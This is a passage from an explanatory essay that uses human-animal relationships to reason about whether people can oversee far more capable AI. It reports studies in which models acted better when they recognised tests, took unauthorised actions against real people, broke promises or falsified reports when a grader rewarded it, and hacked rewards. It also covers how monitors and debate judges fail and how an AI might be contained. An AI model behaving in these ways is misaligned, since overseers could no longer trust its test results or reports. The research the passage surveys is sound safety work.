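Commenters on Grace's post objected that people can communicate with dogs and horses to some extent, but usually own them instead of bargaining with them, and breed more suitable animals if the existing ones will not cooperate. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and still took their labour by force, so communication may be necessary for trade but does not guarantee it. Other commenters doubted that language is all ants lack, since ants that agreed to leave a house would probably be back within a week. Grace allows that ants may also lack the memory and concepts to keep a bargain.

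A harder problem for her argument is that an AI might be able to replace people. According to the economic theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write ten reports or do ten inspections in an hour, while a person can write one report or do four inspections. For each inspection, the AI gives up one report it could have written, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report. If the AI trades the person half a report for each inspection, both gain.

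Suppose that the land and energy that support the person could run a second copy of the AI. The copy would do ten inspections an hour instead of four, and nobody would have to pay it. Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better for both parties than having nothing to do with each other, but not that it is better for the stronger party than taking the other's resources.

Even an AI that could take everything might hold back for a time. A ruler who expects to tax people for years has reason to leave them enough to keep working, and people may get better terms if they can move to a rival. But these incentives protect people only while their work is worth more than the resources they use. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, though she thinks people may remain useful for some tasks for a while. Once AI can replace them, humans would be in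 a similar position to honeyguides in places where people can buy sugar and have less need of the birds to find honey.

### What ants could ask for

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether people would know what to request of an AI, leaving aside whether it would obey them. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting AI to act as people want. Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with their wishes, and he writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these humans.

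In the first scenario, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They do these jobs well, but never develop science because the ants have no concept of it. When a disease kills ants in large numbers, the humans do not know what to do.

In the second, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They end up farming anteaters over much of the land and releasing them beside ant colonies so that they can kill the anteaters there. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and the humans could not even explain to them what an anteater farm is.

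The humans in the fourth memoir are free to study whatever they like, but they can help the ants only by giving them information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against a deadly fungus.

In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. The council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. Asking the ants is hopeless, and the council's members disagree about the answer.

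Conitzer argues that the weaker party's concepts may be too limited to state what it wants. Ants that allow only actions they understand rule out medicine, but if they set a goal and leave the method to the humans, they may get anteater farms. It may not make sense to ask what ants would want from space travel, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature. If the council decided to maximise the ants' pleasure, it would be following its own ethical views instead of the ants' wishes.

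Grace partly answers this by pointing out that an offer such as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be very useful to ants and requires few concepts. Both can be right, since a creature that can accept a simple deal may still be unable to ask for most of what a stronger partner could do for it.

It also matters how much the weaker party hopes to gain. Of these four memoirs, only the one with the anteater farms clearly leaves the ants worse off than they would have been without humans. In the two about disease, the ants miss out on a cure they would not have had anyway. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for limits like these, but wants them to acknowledge what they would be giving up. Even the modest aim of avoiding harm can fail, though, as it did when the ants made the simple request for protection from anteaters.

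### Choosing the animal

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objects that people often choose such analogies for the mood they set. One of his examples compares developing AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that may be charming but could tear off its keeper's face when it grows up. Barnett asks why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee analogy illustrates that a kind upbringing could fail, but not how likely that is with AI. Hinton has compared AI to a tiger cub when warning about it and to a mother when proposing a solution.

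Barnett would prefer people to argue directly about how AI works. He expects AI systems to share many human concepts, because people train them on human data and select them for roles in human society. One reply is that his forecast also depends on informal judgement about which trends will continue, and that an analogy at least makes the reasoning visible.

Barnett is right that an animal analogy is weak evidence about how AI will behave. Pet dogs, farmed chickens and the Falkland Islands wolf all dealt with humans, a much more intelligent species, and fared very differently, so a large gap in intelligence predicts little by itself. Animals are more useful for finding out which conditions made the difference, such as whether people could easily replace the animals. We can then ask whether the same conditions will hold for AI.

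### Testing how AI treats weaker agents

Researchers could also observe directly how an AI treats weaker agents. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose a "Shepherd Test", named after someone who looks after a flock but sometimes kills animals in it. Their main example is a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often malfunctions and a simulated pet that needs recharging. The household robot earns rewards only for how well the household runs, and has no rules about how to treat the others. Researchers would see whether it helps the pet reach its charger or sacrifices the weaker machines for efficiency, and would ask it to justify its choices.

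This design can put the weaker machines' needs in conflict with the main robot's rewards. That is an advantage, since Russell's chicken never saw how the farmer behaved in such a conflict. But the conditions for passing are strange. The AI gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for using weaker agents for its own goals, controlling them, caring for them without direct benefit, and protecting itself. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-protection, but its score for care must fall between two limits.

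An AI that passes therefore treats weaker agents roughly as people treat animals, which does not make it safe. Bouneffouf and his co-authors also write that such an AI would avoid "domesticating" humans, but the scores don't ensure this. Their proposal is conceptual, and they did not test it in an experiment. The results of such an experiment might not apply to humans, because a robot that leaves a toy broken may have correctly judged that the toy cannot suffer.

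### Differences between animals and humans

Humans build and train AI, whereas no animal designed the people it depends on. Developers can change a system before releasing it, or decide not to build it. This is a great advantage, but only a small number of companies and governments have it, and many more people will live with the results. It will also shrink if AI takes over designing its successors.

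People also have language. They can publish what an AI did, so others can learn from a mistake even if the victim does not survive it, whereas a dog that someone has misled cannot describe that person to other dogs. People can also question the AI and make detailed agreements with it. However, language makes people vulnerable in a way that animals are not, because an AI that argues well could talk people into harming themselves.

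Unlike animals, humans can also make laws about the partnership while they are still the stronger partner, and set up inspectors and courts to enforce them. Those laws would mainly bind the companies that develop AI, and would work only if inspectors could recognise a violation.

Humans can also study AI scientifically. A chicken cannot investigate how the farmer treated earlier flocks, but researchers can run the same AI model thousands of times, change one detail of a situation and examine the model's internal workings. Such experiments are less informative if the model can detect the test.

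Evolution is a less encouraging difference. Humans descend from a long line of mammals that cared for helpless young, and the human response to infant-like features extends to puppies. AI did not evolve beside people and has inherited no such response. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton used those words about AI in a Guardian interview. AI still has some things in common with humans because it learns from their writing. That writing includes both loving descriptions of dogs and instructions for slaughtering cattle, so an AI could learn either attitude towards weaker creatures.

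Nobody knows how large the gap between humans and AI will become. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then contribute usefully to decisions, given enough effort and help. He doubts that the gap will stay this small, since there may be important things that humans cannot learn to understand. He finds it more realistic that AI could be far ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others, which could be dangerous even if the gap were nothing like the one between humans and ants.

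The gap in ability between humans and AI may also change quickly. Dogs have had thousands of years to adapt to people, whose intelligence has probably changed little in that time. A person who has learned how far to rely on one AI system may soon have to learn it again for a more capable one.

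## Which mechanisms carry over to human oversight of AI

A person who must keep relearning how far to rely on AI needs some way to judge its work. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's early experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* explains that most methods try to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, one AI may look for flaws in another's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several other proposals, including debates between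 AI systems.

Several mechanisms protected animals in their dealings with people, but only under certain conditions. The table lists those conditions and the kind of evidence that exists for the human case.

| Mechanism | What made it work for animals | Evidence for people overseeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Crows soon felt the harm and could recognise the trapper's mask | Tests of whether models notice that they are in a test |
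| Selection | Belyaev could see which foxes stayed calm, and they were unlikely to fake it | Experiments on what training teaches models to pursue |
| Comparing informants | Dogs slightly preferred the more accurate of two people | Experiments with debates |
| Own domain and refusal | Guide dogs could perceive the traffic and refuse to move | Experiments on judging research; the rest is argument |
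| Incentives and outside rules | Hunters needed honeyguides; armed rangers protected gorillas | Almost entirely analogy |

### Track record

A track record is useful if feedback comes soon and the partner behaves the same way later. In AI work, the wait for feedback varies widely. A programmer can run AI-written code and see within seconds whether it works, but may not discover a rare security fault for years. By then the company may have replaced the model that wrote the code.

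A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, encountered this problem while studying an incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how models took unauthorised actions against real people during the institute's cybersecurity tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated tasks and measured how often they exceeded the task's limits.

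Newer models from Anthropic did so less often than an earlier one, but they also suspected much more often that the task was a test of their alignment. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or only better at recognising tests.

A model's written reasoning may not show everything it can recognise. The earlier model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. In a separate evaluation, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell test scenarios from records of real use when asked. This doesn't establish that the models notice the difference unprompted or act on it.

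Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it believed real people could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from the models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition matters. Suppose a model is equally likely to be one that always behaves well or one that misbehaves half the time, but only in tests it does not recognise. If the second kind recognises a share a of all tests, its chance of passing n tests in a row is

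((1 + a) / 2)ⁿ

After 100 clean tests, the chance that the model is the bad kind falls from 50 per cent to 0.6 per cent if a is 0.9, but only to 38 per cent if a is 0.99. If the model recognises every test, the chance stays at 50 per cent, and the testers have learned as little as Russell's chicken did from being fed. A few tests that the model cannot recognise are therefore more useful than many that it can. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but the model may recognise 100 versions of one scenario by the same feature.

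### Selection by the weaker partner

Developers shape AI partly through reinforcement learning. A grader, often an automated program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But a model may learn to work out what the grader scores highly and pursue that, even when the developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking.

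Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that shares its developers' aims behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy then adopted the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preference above the users'. The documents had to describe users as preferring a different style because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

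The method was tested on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trying to please, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

The researchers then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

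Another experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

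Comparing the two cases suggests that training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward. If the researchers had tested only the case where the grader rewarded honesty, they would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports.

These figures come from unfinished versions of a model without safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that people used. The trend was also weaker in some coding tests. The size of the effect also varies between models. After training that encouraged cheating on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

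The experiments still support the worry that people may train AI to please whoever judges it, much as they bred flat-faced dogs for their looks. Unlike a dog, though, a model may study what its judge likes, and it can then change its behaviour when it believes the judge has changed.

### Debate between informants

Dogs choosing between an accurate and an inaccurate person had to rely on each person's past behaviour, because pointing conveys no reasons. But a person can ask two AI systems to explain themselves and criticise each other.

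In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two equally capable AI systems defend different answers before a human or weaker AI judge. They hoped that if one debater made a false claim, the other would expose it in a way the judge could follow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes early experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images. Later studies found that debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so part of the benefit came from supplying missing evidence.

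*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

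This is encouraging, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. People in the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had more mistakes to correct than those who heard one adviser. Even after the debate, about two in five were wrong. Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but this difference was not statistically reliable either. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

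Debate did not consistently help weaker AI judges. One model's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debate, while another's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that fall may be due to chance. Discussion among several AI judges could also make their judgements worse. When all the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The opposite was true on more varied panels.

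Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

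In the pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to separate these causes from general differences in ability. A single criticism helped about as much as a longer exchange, so the benefit seems to come from having a specific fault to check. If the critic gives an input that makes a program fail, the judge can see the problem directly, much as chimpanzees could see which step was useless once the puzzle box was transparent.

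Training with debate might also be better at selecting for what people want. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which it led to less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) than a standard method did. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A better judge may therefore reduce the problem found in o3 without removing it.

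### How success changes with the gap

Even a method that works now may fail against a more capable AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having AI models of different strengths play games as overseer or opponent. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is E₁ and the opponent's is E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

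1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the overseer wins about one time in eleven.

The relationship between general ability and skill differs from game to game, so the researchers estimated it separately for each one. They also considered oversight in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

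| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot deliberately hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep an AI contained in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but guessing would succeed half the time. The estimates generally fall as the capability gap grows, with debate approaching 50 per cent.

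Working in steps helps when oversight is already the easier job, but it can hurt when neither side has the advantage. Suppose an oversight game favours neither side at equal general ability, and skill at it rises point for point with general ability. Working in one step, an overseer then has a 9 per cent chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points more capable. With two steps of 200 points, each has a 24 per cent chance of success, but both must succeed, and the chance of that is only 6 per cent. If the game instead gives the overseer an 800-point advantage at equal general ability, the chance of success is 91 per cent with one step and 94 per cent with two.

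The estimates depend on simple games between AI models that the researchers told to act as opponents, and they provide little direct evidence about human overseers. The measure of general ability came from a public website where people compare chatbots' answers, so it may partly reflect which style people like. Encouragingly, greater general ability helped overseers more than opponents in every game except the one about code.

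The number of attempts also matters. If a single failure is irreversible, as when an animal's first mistake kills it, and each round of oversight fails with probability p, the chance of getting through k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. That chance falls to about half after 69 rounds if p is 1 per cent, and after seven rounds if p is 10 per cent.

### Keeping decisions people can check

A guide dog team works partly because the dog can perceive a car that its handler has missed. People overseeing AI could similarly keep the decisions they can check and leave other work to AI. For example, they could let AI write code but decide for themselves whether a new model is safe to release. But the decisions people most want to keep may be among the hardest to make well.

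*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on aligning their successors. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically wrong. Assessing a future model's safety from a set of experiments may be one such task.

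They argue that this research could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Training AI to win reviewers' approval tends to remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the rest. Suppose a body of work has 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, or 50 in all. If training removes exactly the errors they found, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain, and the next review at the same rates finds only 9. The number of errors has halved, but the number reviewers find has fallen by 82 per cent, so the work seems to have improved more than it has.

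Combining many studies may not solve this. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they share an assumption that would make them all wrong if it were false, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because agents may share training data and even be copies of the same model.

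Other sciences also make such mistakes, but later experiments often correct them. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and physicists later gave up the idea when the evidence went against it. But a false assessment of an AI's safety could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Some alignment work is easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures that already had public tests, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced them. People could compare the scores before and after, though they still had to decide whether the tests measured the right thing.

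In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a task without such a score, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated AI-written proposals. At first, they agreed with other researchers' preferences only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. After discussing their disagreements in pairs, they agreed 68 per cent of the time on judgements in which they had strong confidence.

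The final test kept 92 pairs where a confident researcher had seen a large difference in quality. The researchers' estimated accuracy on these pairs was 77 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the best AI model. Most models did no better than chance. People therefore have an advantage on this task for now, but Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts, who could agree and still be wrong about which proposals would have led to better research. The low agreement at the start also suggests that one expert's veto would be a poor safeguard here, and that discussion would improve it.

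A person who keeps the authority to make a decision must also be able to refuse. A guide dog's mistaken refusal usually does little harm, but delaying an AI model may do a company serious harm if its rivals do not wait. Detection dog handlers often kept searching when the dog found nothing, and a company could similarly keep testing a model until it passed. It might help to agree beforehand which results would stop a release. These lessons are analogies, and none of the oversight experiments described here tested whether companies would accept such refusals. People may also fail to recognise what they should refuse if, as Conitzer argues, they lack the concepts to understand it.

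### Incentives and outside rules

AI systems currently depend on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, much as honey-hunters depended on honeyguides, but that does not mean they have interests that lead them to treat people well. The earlier calculation about cooperation applies only to a partner that weighs future gains against present ones, and nobody has established that today's AI systems do this consistently. Even if a future system did, it would have this incentive to cooperate only while it needed people.

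In a related argument about reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues say that a model might pursue a grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. It would then have no reason to please the grader once the grader could no longer affect what it cared about. An animal faces the same problem when it stops being useful. The o3 experiments do not test this part of the argument, because they did not distinguish models that want approval for its own sake from models that want it for another purpose.

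Companies are easier to influence because they need customers and have to obey the law. These pressures give them a reason to build AI that treats people well, but they protect people only if the companies can control what they build. They also work badly when customers cannot tell good work from work that only looks good.

There is little evidence on whether rules can influence an AI directly. In their experiments on coding style, Højmark and colleagues also set the grader's preference against an invented European law. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly here too. But the researchers chose this law as a comparison because they expected it to matter little to the models, so the result provides almost no evidence about how an AI would treat a real law against serious harm.

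To enforce any rules, inspectors also need access to the systems they inspect. After the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed on terms for sharing records and gave an independent testing organisation access to those records. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training which favoured finishing tasks had contributed to the models' behaviour, but they didn't have enough information about that training to confirm this. A law could require companies to provide such information, though inspectors would still have to understand it.
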